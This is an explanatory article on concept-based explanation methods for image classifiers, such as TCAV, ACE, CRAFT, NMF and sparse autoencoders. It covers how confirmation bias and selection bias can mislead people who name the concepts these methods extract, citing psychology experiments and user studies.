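# Concept-based explanations of vision networks and confirmation bias in reading them

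## What concept explanations show, and how a reader can be misled

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained image-recognition network responds to in terms a person can recognise, such as a saw blade, a patch of dirt or a dog's ear. Researchers search the network's internal activity for patterns that recur across many images, then use pictures to show each pattern to a person, who says what it stands for. Engineers want these explanations so they can understand a network's mistakes and catch networks that give right answers for bad reasons, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. The person's interpretation is the weak point, because people often find what they expected to find in a picture, and a wrong account of a network can look just as convincing as a right one.

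### Layers, activations and directions

An image classifier takes an image and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "shovel" or "chain saw". The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute the scores in a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, called its activation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until its scores agree with the labels that people gave to the training images. Nobody specifies what the units in the middle layers should respond to, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

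A layer with p units turns each image into a vector of p activations, or a point in a p-dimensional space. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) splits the network f into two functions at a chosen layer. The function g maps an image x to its activations at that layer, and h maps those activations to the output, so f(x) = h(g(x)). Concept methods work on the activations g(x).

A concept, in the technical sense, is a direction in this activation space that someone proposes as standing for something recognisable. The vector giving that direction is called a concept activation vector, and a set of these vectors for a class or a model is a concept bank. Suppose a layer has three units and someone proposes the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) for dirt. One photograph produces the activations (4, 3, 0). The simplest way to measure how strongly it activates the concept is to multiply the two vectors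 entry by entry and add the results: 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 5. Another photograph produces (0, 0, 5), which gives 0. The two activation vectors have the same length, but only the first points along the proposed direction. In this example, the concept is a fixed mixture of the first two units rather than a single unit.

A direction is a list of numbers, so researchers use images to illustrate it. They can display exemplars, the real images or crops that activate the concept most strongly, or use feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts a synthetic image until it activates the concept strongly. The meaning a person gives the concept after seeing these images is their own interpretation.

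### "Where" and "what"

Concept methods grew out of dissatisfaction with attribution maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered for an output. Fel and colleagues object that such a map shows which part of an image affected the output, but not what about that part mattered. Any region of a photograph has a colour, a texture, a shape and an object it belongs to, and the map does not separate these. If the map highlights an astronaut's legs, it does not show whether the fabric, the outline or the ground behind them raised the score.

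Readers tend to supply meaning that an explanation does not contain. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinician who uses a network to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. The heatmaps highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. The clinician knows fatty liver as a condition, and so may conclude that the network has learned to detect it. But the heatmap contains only numbers attached to pixels, and individual pixels have no medical meaning, so the medical interpretation comes from the clinician.

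A concept method is supposed to do better by separating the evidence by concept. It ranks several directions by their influence on the output, gives each its own set of pictures, and produces a heatmap for each, called a concept attribution map, that marks where in the image it is active.

### The astronaut and the shovel

The opening example of *CRAFT* shows how a concept explanation differs from an ordinary attribution map. The network is a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Given a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, it outputs "shovel". An attribution map marks the parts of the picture that mattered but doesn't explain the error. Fel and colleagues then apply CRAFT, which extracts concepts automatically from the network's activations, and report the two concepts that most influenced the decision.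 They call one "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and the other "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow off a driveway. By their account, the network treated the astronaut's trousers as ski pants, probably because its training data included no astronaut's trousers.

This explanation may well be true, but people chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants". The algorithm produced only two directions, an influence score for each, some crops and two heatmaps. Crops of padded trousers against snow would also fit "creased padded fabric" or "legs on pale ground". An engineer who reads the concept as ski pants might add photographs of people shovelling in other clothes, but if the concept is really legs on pale ground, those photographs would do little good unless the ground changed too. The influence score cannot be used to choose between these names, because it measures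 only how much a direction affects the output.

The story about snowy driveways also makes the name easier to accept, because it explains the error so neatly that a reader has little reason to look for another.

### Confirmation bias

Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experimental literature, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. He distinguishes it from a lawyer's deliberate case-building, because the biased person selects evidence without noticing. An engineer who hopes that a network is sound has a motive to interpret its concepts favourably, but Nickerson finds the bias well documented in people who are indifferent to the outcome as well.

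The best-known demonstration is a number puzzle from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the triple 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down triples of their own, each with a reason, and after each one Wason said whether it conformed. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. One 19-year-old student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5. All four conformed, and she wrongly announced that two is added each time. Her next three announcements restated nearly the same rule in different words: the middle number is the mean of the other two, the differences are equal, and the same number is added each time. She found the correct rule after 17 minutes, only once she had tried 1, 4, 9. It was any three numbers in increasing order.

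Six of the 29 participants gave the correct rule at their first announcement, and 22 gave a wrong one. Those who were right had looked for cases that could disprove their guess. They tried 8 triples on average before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong, and far more of their triples conflicted with reasons they had given earlier.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a positive test strategy, in which people examine cases where they expect a property to be present or already know that it is. This strategy often works well, so it is too simple to say that people should always try to refute themselves. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", the student's 1, 3, 5 would have drawn a "no" and refuted her guess. The strategy failed her because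 every triple "rising by two" also fits the actual rule, "rising", so testing triples that fitted her guess could never refute it.

A concept's exemplars, its top-scoring crops, include only images that activate the concept. If one of them doesn't fit a reader's interpretation, the reader can tell that the interpretation is too narrow. But the reader can't tell from these crops whether it is too broad, because images that fit the interpretation without activating the concept are not shown. The reader may also miss that an interpretation is too narrow. For example, a concept that responds to tents and tarpaulins as well as trousers could have only trousers among its ten strongest crops.

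Nickerson uses the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly such evidence supports a hypothesis. An observation D supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that p(D | H) / p(D | not H) exceeds 1, but people commonly consider only the numerator. Suppose crops of padded trousers are 90% likely if the concept is ski pants and 80% likely if it is padded fabric of any kind. The ratio is then about 1.1, so the crops are only weak evidence for "ski pants" over padded fabric, however well they seem to match it.

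Expectation can also change what people report seeing. Nickerson describes a study by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a test. The group that believed she came from a wealthy background rated her performance above grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below. Chapman and Chapman showed participants drawings of human figures paired with statements about the people who drew them. The drawings and statements were paired so that they were unrelated, but participants reported the relationships they expected.

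Less is known about whether readers of network explanations behave in the same way. In 2023 Cinà and colleagues described empirical research on confirmation bias in explainable AI as scarce. *HIVE* (2021) uses the term in reporting an experiment where participants saw a network's prediction with a visual explanation and said how confident they were in the prediction. With all four explanation methods, they tended to believe the network whether or not it was right. This is worrying, but the paper's use of the term is looser than Nickerson's definition. The experimenters withheld the names of the classes to remove prior knowledge, so participants had few specific beliefs to confirm. They also compared the results with chance, not with a group that saw no explanation, so the tendency may reflect a general trust in computers.

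A more recent experiment comes closer to concept pictures. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI about whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared a feature with the original image, the AI was using that feature; if the feature varied, it was not. Participants gave higher ratings when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same (60.1 out of 100, against 48.5 when it varied). For the scene background, which had no bearing on the danger, the ratings were 55.0 when it stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. An AI that relies on the background should be rated lower, and an instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity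 casts doubt on robustness. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred constant ones. The study did not ask anyone to name a concept, so it does not directly test biased naming, but it does suggest that people can see repeated signs of a flaw without rating the system lower for it.

### Three different faults

Confirmation bias is a fault in how a person gathers or weighs evidence, whereas selection bias is a fault in the set of images and would mislead even an impartial reader. Selection bias can arise in the probe dataset (the images on which researchers run the trained network to find or describe its concepts) or later, when they pick which crops to display. Fel and colleagues point out that anyone who studies a class using only correctly classified images will miss important failures; the astronaut, for example, would never appear in a set of correctly classified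 shovels.

An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning it does not match what the network computes. A careful reader can then still reach a false conclusion, even from representative images.

The three faults are easy to confuse, and *CRAFT* uses the phrase "confirmation bias" for more than one of them. In the main text, Fel and colleagues worry that the concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones the network uses to classify images. This is a problem of faithfulness, and it becomes confirmation bias when a person accepts a concept because it makes sense. To address it, they alter each concept and measure how much the network's output changes.

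Fel and colleagues write in the appendix that some clusters of crops are hard to define or label, which may induce both confirmation and selection bias. Measuring influence doesn't solve this problem, because a direction can matter a great deal and still have the wrong name. They suggest adding other kinds of descriptions, such as synthetic pictures or automatic captions for the crops. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from an overlapping team, claims that synthetic pictures of concepts do reduce the risk.

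CRAFT never uses the dataset's labels. To explain "shovel", it collects the images that the network classified as shovels, including the astronaut, rather than those people labelled as shovels. In the appendix, Fel and colleagues describe this as a step towards reducing confirmation bias and explicitly do not claim that it removes the bias. This modest claim seems right, because using predictions keeps human opinion about what a shovel looks like out of the choice of images. But that mainly addresses bias in selection. A person still looks at the crops and picks the word, and none of the paper's experiments measures whether that person is any less biased as a result.

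### Where errors enter

The work goes through five stages, and a different error can enter at each.

1. Finding the concepts. Researchers who test only concepts they chose in advance will miss whatever they did not think of. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes this objection to earlier methods, because networks often rely on shortcuts, features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data, and these can surprise the people who built them. Automatic extraction avoids the fixed list, but researchers still choose the images, and often the layer, and at a badly chosen layer several concepts can blend into one.

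2. Checking that the network uses them. A network may represent something without relying on it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) notes that finding whiskers in a network's internal representation of a cat does not guarantee that the whiskers play any part in its decision.

3. Picturing them. The strongest crops may be untypical of everything that activates the concept, and a synthetic image may owe some of its appearance to the algorithm that made it.

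4. Naming them. This is where expectation has the most room, since the crops usually fit several names and the reader has to stop at one.

5. Testing the names. A person who checks "ski pants" against more photographs of skiers will probably see it confirmed, and so would a person who believed in "padded fabric". Images that separate the two names, such as a sleeping bag or a padded jacket, tell the tester more.

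## Choosing a method for finding concepts

An analyst who wants to explain a network through concepts must first decide where the concepts will come from. One option is to list concepts, such as stripes, grass and wheels, and look for a direction in the network's activations that matches each one. The other is to run an algorithm that searches the activations and then name the results. The algorithm isn't limited to a fixed list, but it relies on assumptions about what a concept looks like, how often it occurs and how concepts combine, which the analyst also chooses.

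### Concepts named in advance

The best-known method for named concepts is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find a direction for "striped", the analyst runs the network on photographs of striped things and on random photographs, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier divides the activation space with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the striped side.

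Suppose a layer has two units, with the striped photographs clustered around the activations (5, 2) and the random ones around (1, 2). If both clusters are round and equally spread out, the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them and the CAV is (1, 0). If instead most of the striped photographs were taken outdoors and the second unit responds to daylight, the striped cluster could sit at (5, 6). The boundary would then tilt, and the CAV would be roughly (0.7, 0.7). The analyst would still call this vector "striped", although half of what it measures is daylight.

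Kim and colleagues give examples of a CAV picking up things associated with its concept. When they used a CAV trained on photographs labelled "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the three highest-ranked pictures were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties that chief executives wear. When they used a CAV for "model women" to sort pictures of neckties, the top three showed women wearing neckties. They suggest using this kind of sorting to reveal biases in the example images.

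TCAV needs few images, and some of the experiments used only 30 from a search engine. But any set of images yields a concept activation vector (CAV), even a random set. As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and accept the concept only if its influence on the class is consistent. This should rule out a set of images with nothing in common, but not a set of striped images that were all taken outdoors, because daylight is also a consistent pattern and may well influence the class.

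A better defence is what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV, for which the analyst trains the classifier to separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. If all three sets were taken outdoors, daylight no longer helps the classifier tell them apart. But the analyst still has to think of the right contrast, and someone who hasn't noticed the daylight has no reason to control for it.

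TCAV depends on the analyst's list of concepts and idea of a typical example, and it assumes that a single direction can represent each concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) objects to the list in particular, because the number of possible concepts has no limit. An analyst who tests only "stripes" on zebra images can learn that stripes matter, but not whether the savannah in the background does too.

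### How much depends on the labelled images

Many methods that explain a network through named concepts rely on a probe dataset, a set of images in which people have already labelled objects, parts and textures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of probe dataset changes the explanation. They explained the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images).

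The first method was a simple regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the Pascal list included a tyre and a dog. The second method, NetDissect, labels individual units with the concepts that activate them strongly. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels with the two datasets, and one unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

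The result for TCAV is the most troubling. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on each dataset and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1. Yet both versions recognised their concepts well, with mean scores of 92.0 and 88.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They suspect that the datasets differ too much in content. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. The main text of the paper doesn't compare vectors trained on two halves of the same dataset, so some of the disagreement may come from the training procedure rather than the images. Either way, an analyst who trains a CAV that recognises rocks has found only one of several very different directions that recognise them about as well.

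Ramaswamy and colleagues next examined whether the network could plausibly be using the concepts at all. Someone who explains "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises beds and infers the bedroom from them. If so, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. The researchers trained linear models to predict each concept from the features of a ResNet18. They scored them by normalised average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain something above images that don't, adjusted for how common that thing is. The median concept in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, scored 7.6%, against 37.5% for the median scene class. The gap was wider on a dataset of bird species, where the concepts scored 2.3% and the species 65.9%.

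Explanations often use concepts that are harder to learn than the classes they explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at ten random scene classes, each explained by its five most important concepts under a method called IBD, and every class had at least one such concept. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from toilet at 39.9% down to screen door at 9.6%. This suggests that some explanations contain what tends to occur alongside a class instead of what the network relies on. Ramaswamy and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and they consider ease of learning necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The scores don't prove that the network ignores toilets, since it might use information that a linear model can't easily read from these features.

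They also asked how many concepts a person can handle. NetDissect uses 1,197 concepts and IBD uses 660. Their online study had 125 participants, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Three groups received explanations built from 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten images, these participants marked which concepts were present, saw the resulting scores for four classes, and chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images per class and no concepts.

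| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct class | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Longer lists of concepts took more time and made people worse at spotting what was in the picture. None of the lists helped much more than plain examples did, and accuracy varied far more between participants, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points, than between conditions. When participants were then told how often explanations of different lengths matched the network and chose between them, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64.

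Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 concepts is the upper bound for an explanation. The evidence for that exact number is thin, because recognition had already dropped at 16 and nobody tried the task with more than 32. Still, people can only handle a limited number of concepts, which is a problem for any method that produces hundreds, because a person or a ranking method has to select the few that are shown. Ramaswamy and colleagues also recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, but they admit that few labelled datasets exist.

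### Letting an algorithm propose the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) to find concepts without labels. It starts from 50 training images of one class. A segmentation algorithm, which groups neighbouring pixels that look alike, cuts each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture. ACE enlarges each piece to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey, and records the network's activations for it at one layer. K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, then sorts the pieces into 25 clusters by their activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE ranks them by TCAV's importance score.

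Before the ranking, ACE keeps only the 40 pieces nearest to each centre and drops clusters that have few members or come from only one or a few images. This leaves at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 pieces (145 from each of 50 images). Ghorbani and colleagues reason that a piece unlike its neighbours is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to matter for the class, such as grass that appears in a single photograph of a police van.

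ACE found concepts that few analysts would have listed. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48.

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues list four faults in ACE. A piece can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows two things. The user has to pick the layer. The clean-up discards an unknown amount of information. And the grey fill may affect the activations, so some clusters may reflect the shape of the fill instead of the content of the piece. CRAFT uses rectangular crops, which need no fill.

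Of these, the clean-up matters most for confirmation bias, because it removes the material that would surprise a reader. Ghorbani and colleagues made meaningfulness to people one of the method's three aims, and they tried several clustering procedures and chose the one that gave the best results. A cluster that looks incoherent may be the algorithm's mistake, but they acknowledge that it may also contain things that the network represents similarly and people don't see as similar. The rule against rare clusters can also hide the cause of an error. If one shovel picture in a thousand showed an astronaut, ACE would probably discard the trousers as irrelevant to the class, although an engineer would need to see them to understand that error.

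ACE can also return several concepts where a reader would see one. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similar importance. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three separately or whether they should be merged into "ocean". A reader who merges them because they share a word is assuming, without evidence, that the network treats them as one concept.

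### Factorising the activations

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the clusters with a matrix factorisation. The method doesn't cut up the images, because the network's last convolutional layer already divides each one into a coarse grid, with a vector of activations for every position. It stacks all the vectors from a class's images into one table, then approximates that table by the product of two smaller ones. One holds a few directions, and the other records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Neither may contain negative numbers, so the technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

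A position can now express several concepts at once, to different degrees. Multiplying the factorisation's two tables also gives back an approximation of the original activations, which the rest of the network can turn into a prediction. The difference between this prediction and the original one shows how much the explanation has lost, a check that ACE does not offer.

Fel and colleagues object in *CRAFT* that this approach ties concepts to places, so that grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top count as different concepts. This seems overstated. Zhang and colleagues put all positions into the same table and extract one shared set of directions, and a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so grass should produce similar vectors wherever it appears. The vectors may still differ somewhat because each also depends on the surroundings of its position. The other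 objection in *CRAFT*, that the user must choose the layer, clearly applies. Zhang and colleagues assume that the last layer suits concepts best, partly because importance can be calculated exactly there.

One paper compared non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) with k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. In the paper's user study, 157 people saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region belonged to, with each concept shown through five pictures. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

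| Network and dataset | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The study is therefore evidence for choosing NMF over PCA for readability, but only weak evidence against clustering. It also used clustering on grid positions, without ACE's segments or clean-up.

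On the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, participants who saw PCA concepts matched 37.8% of regions correctly and reported 78.3% confidence, while those who saw NMF concepts matched 74.4% correctly and reported 77.7% confidence. The pattern was similar on Inception-V3, and people were noticeably less confident about PCA only with the bird images. People can thus feel they understand a set of pictures about equally well whether or not they can use it. An analyst who chooses between methods by looking at a few examples risks the same mistake.

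### One problem under different constraints

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that these algorithms all solve versions of one problem, dictionary learning. Let A be the table of activations, with a row for each image or crop and a column for each unit. The goal is to find tables U and V that minimize the squared error of the approximation A ≈ UVᵀ. The columns of V are the concept activation vectors, which together form the dictionary. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one image or crop. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

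| Method | Constraint | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, as in ACE | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Each crop shows exactly one |
| PCA | The columns of V are perpendicular | They vary across images and do not overlap |
| NMF, as in CRAFT and Zhang and colleagues | U and V contain no negative numbers | They add up and never cancel |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U, with at most K non-zero entries per row | Many exist, but few occur at once |

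The concepts a reader attributes to a network depend partly on which of these constraints someone chose beforehand, even when the activations are the same. For example, a layer might have two units, and a class of dog pictures might have three equally common kinds of crop: ears at (2, 0), paws at (0, 2), and crops with both at (2, 2). K-means with three clusters gives three concepts, "ear", "paw" and "ear with paw". NMF with two directions gives "ear" and "paw", and treats the third kind of crop as a mixture. The first direction from PCA is (0.7, −0.7), which means roughly "more ear and less paw". A sparse autoencoder needs a third direction for the mixed crops if it may use only one direction at a time, but "ear" and "paw" are enough if it may use two.

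PCA also favours features that vary, so it may treat a dog's head as unimportant if every picture of a dog contains one, as Fel and colleagues point out. It can also reconstruct negative activations in layers where the network never produces any. K-means avoids such impossible values but can't represent an activation as a combination of concepts. Fel and colleagues favour NMF as a compromise, and their measurements on ten ImageNet classes mostly fit that description. On a ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They also repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images to test whether the same concepts recurred. K-means was the most stable (0.08, where lower is better), followed by NMF (0.14) and PCA (0.38). They did not include sparse autoencoders in this comparison.

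*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this framework to concept bottleneck models, which make decisions through a layer of labelled concepts. In these models too, the amount of each concept is non-negative, so the labelled concepts and the concepts an algorithm discovers each define a cone, the region of activation space that mixtures of their directions can reach. Researchers can compare the two cones to check whether the discovered concepts cover the ones people would have named.

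### Dictionaries that change between runs

Sparse autoencoders have become popular for large vision networks because researchers can train them on huge datasets with the usual tools of deep learning. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies these by the directions in the dictionary to rebuild the vector. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on several vision networks with variants of NMF. On DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, a common type of sparse autoencoder called TopK accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the activations, compared with 67.4% and 55.5% for the two NMF variants.

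But the autoencoders' concepts varied between training runs. Fel and colleagues trained each one four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. They paired the directions in one dictionary with those in another to give the best overall match, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.54 for TopK and about 0.93 for the NMF variants. In one run, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another, where the nearest direction had a similarity of 0.58. An average near 0.5 could mean that half the concepts survive and half are new, or that every direction shifts partway. Fel and colleagues adopt the first interpretation as an approximation, but the average alone can't establish it.

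To improve stability, the archetypal autoencoder requires each direction in its dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, it uses 32,000 cluster centres in place of the full data, and a relaxed version allows small departures from the averages. The relaxed version rebuilt activations about as well as TopK (89.3%) and scored 0.93 for stability.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes that score. Two ordinary autoencoders start from different random dictionaries and grow more alike during training, which is evidence that the data pull them towards the same concepts. The archetypal runs all start from the same dictionary of cluster centres, so their agreement at the end can't show that anything drew them together. The code printed in *Archetypal SAE* supports this account, since it starts each direction at exactly one of the centres. *Aligned Training* (2026) repeats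 the criticism but relies on its authors' own concurrent work, so it adds no independent evidence.

The objection seems decisive against the stability score but not against the whole method. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects and checked whether each object got its own concept. This test doesn't depend on agreement between runs. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal version reached 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

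In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) optimise the coefficients separately for each input instead of calculating them in one step with an encoder. Across four vision and language settings, they report that their dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent between random seeds than the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

Instability matters because readers can find a convincing meaning in a concept that the next run would not produce. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, in language models, automatic interpretation gave plausible explanations even for directions that did not recur across seeds. Many directions did recur, so an analyst can train several autoencoders and set aside whatever appears in only one. Recurrence is still weak evidence that a concept's name is right, because a stable method can repeat a mixed concept. K-means, the most stable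 method in the 2023 comparison, would return "ear with paw" as reliably as "ear".

The size of the dictionary also matters. *Archetypal SAE* shows three examples from 16,000 concepts found in DINOv2, including one that is active on barbers but not on their customers. Nobody can look through 16,000 concepts, and authors are likely to print the ones with a clear meaning. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on such a selection. They built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the concept matched to that attribute responded to the change. For the vision networks CLIP and DINOv2, moderate dictionary sizes did best, and very large ones could make the match worse.

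### Concepts with more than one dimension

All the methods so far represent a concept as a single direction. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, lets a concept occupy a subspace spanned by several directions. "Wheel" might then cover wheels seen from the side and from the front, even if the two views have different directions. MCD clusters the activation vectors into subspaces and uses PCA to find the main directions within each cluster. Whatever the concepts don't cover goes into a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the network's score for a class, so the analyst can see how much of the score the concepts leave unexplained.

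*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) introduces HU-MCD, which changes how MCD finds its clusters. HU-MCD first cuts the images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects. To avoid ACE's grey filling, it passes each segment's outline through the layers of the network being explained, together with the image, so that this network largely ignores the area outside the outline.

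In a study comparing HU-MCD, MCD and ACE, 41 people looked at image regions from ten ImageNet classes and chose which of five concepts each region belonged to. Every participant saw examples from all three methods and could select up to three concepts or none. Participants also said which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| Method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts recognised | Recognised and given a distinct description |
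|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions. This was because, as Grobrügge and colleagues observed, the concepts within a class were so alike that people could recognise each one and still not tell them apart. A reader who sees such concepts one at a time could be satisfied with every name and not notice that several describe nearly the same thing.

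HU-MCD's lead is large, though the study did not include CRAFT. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the more distinct concepts to the segmentation model, which learned from outlines drawn by people. A human idea of where one thing ends and another begins therefore shapes the image pieces before the explained network processes them. Removing HU-MCD's concepts in order of importance reduced the network's accuracy faster than removing those of ACE or MCD, so the concepts matter to the network as well as helping readers. The method also found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog", which an analyst might not have expected. But a pattern that doesn't follow an object's outline, such as a texture running across an animal and the ground beneath it, is less likely to become a concept.

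## Extracting concepts with CRAFT

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability) extracts concepts for one class at a time by applying non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activations of image crops. It can also split concepts that nobody can interpret, and it produces a heatmap for each concept. The analyst must make several choices before and during the calculation, and the same activations can sometimes yield two different sets of concepts that fit equally well.

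### From images to a table of activations

To explain the class "parachute", the analyst collects the images that the network classifies as parachutes, whatever labels people gave them. The analyst then takes random rectangular crops of these images and resizes each crop to the network's input size. Crops could produce unusual activations in a network that normally receives whole photographs. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues reply that modern training procedures already include cropped and mixed images. This argument would not apply to a network trained only on whole photographs.

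Each crop then passes through the network up to a chosen layer. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each unit's activations over all positions in that layer. This step, called global average pooling, produces one vector per crop and discards information about where things appear in the crop.

Ordinary NMF accepts only activations that are zero or positive. Many networks meet this condition because they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Other networks need a different method, so *Archetypal SAE* used two modified versions of NMF when it compared extraction methods.

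With n crops and p units, the result is a table A with n rows and p columns.

### Factorising the table

CRAFT looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖².

This is half the squared error of the approximation A ≈ UWᵀ. W is the concept bank, called V in the general formula for dictionary learning. U again holds the amounts, with a row for each crop and a column for each concept. The analyst chooses the number of concepts, r, which Fel and colleagues set to 25 in all their experiments.

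Suppose a layer has three units, and the analyst has three crops showing padded trousers, snow, and trousers against snow. Two concepts, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), reproduce all the activations exactly.

| Crop | Activations (row of A) | Amount of (1, 0, 1) | Amount of (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Snow | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Trousers against snow | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 3 |

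The last crop contains both concepts: 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 2).

To illustrate a concept, the analyst sorts the crops by the concept's column of U and displays the top ones. For (1, 0, 1), the two crops with trousers tie at 2, so half of the pictures for the trouser concept contain snow. The ranking depends only on how much of the one concept each crop contains. A reader who expects the network to rely on snow could easily include snow in the concept's name.

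The amounts also have no fixed scale. Doubling a concept's vector and halving all its amounts leaves their product unchanged, so the last crop's 2 and 3 do not mean it contains more snow than trousers.

Because NMF can only add its components together, they are often recognisable parts of the data. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this by factorising the pixels of 13,232 photographs of faces into 49 components, many of which look like parts of a face. An earlier experiment by Lee and Seung, which made NMF famous, had found components resembling noses, ears and eyes.

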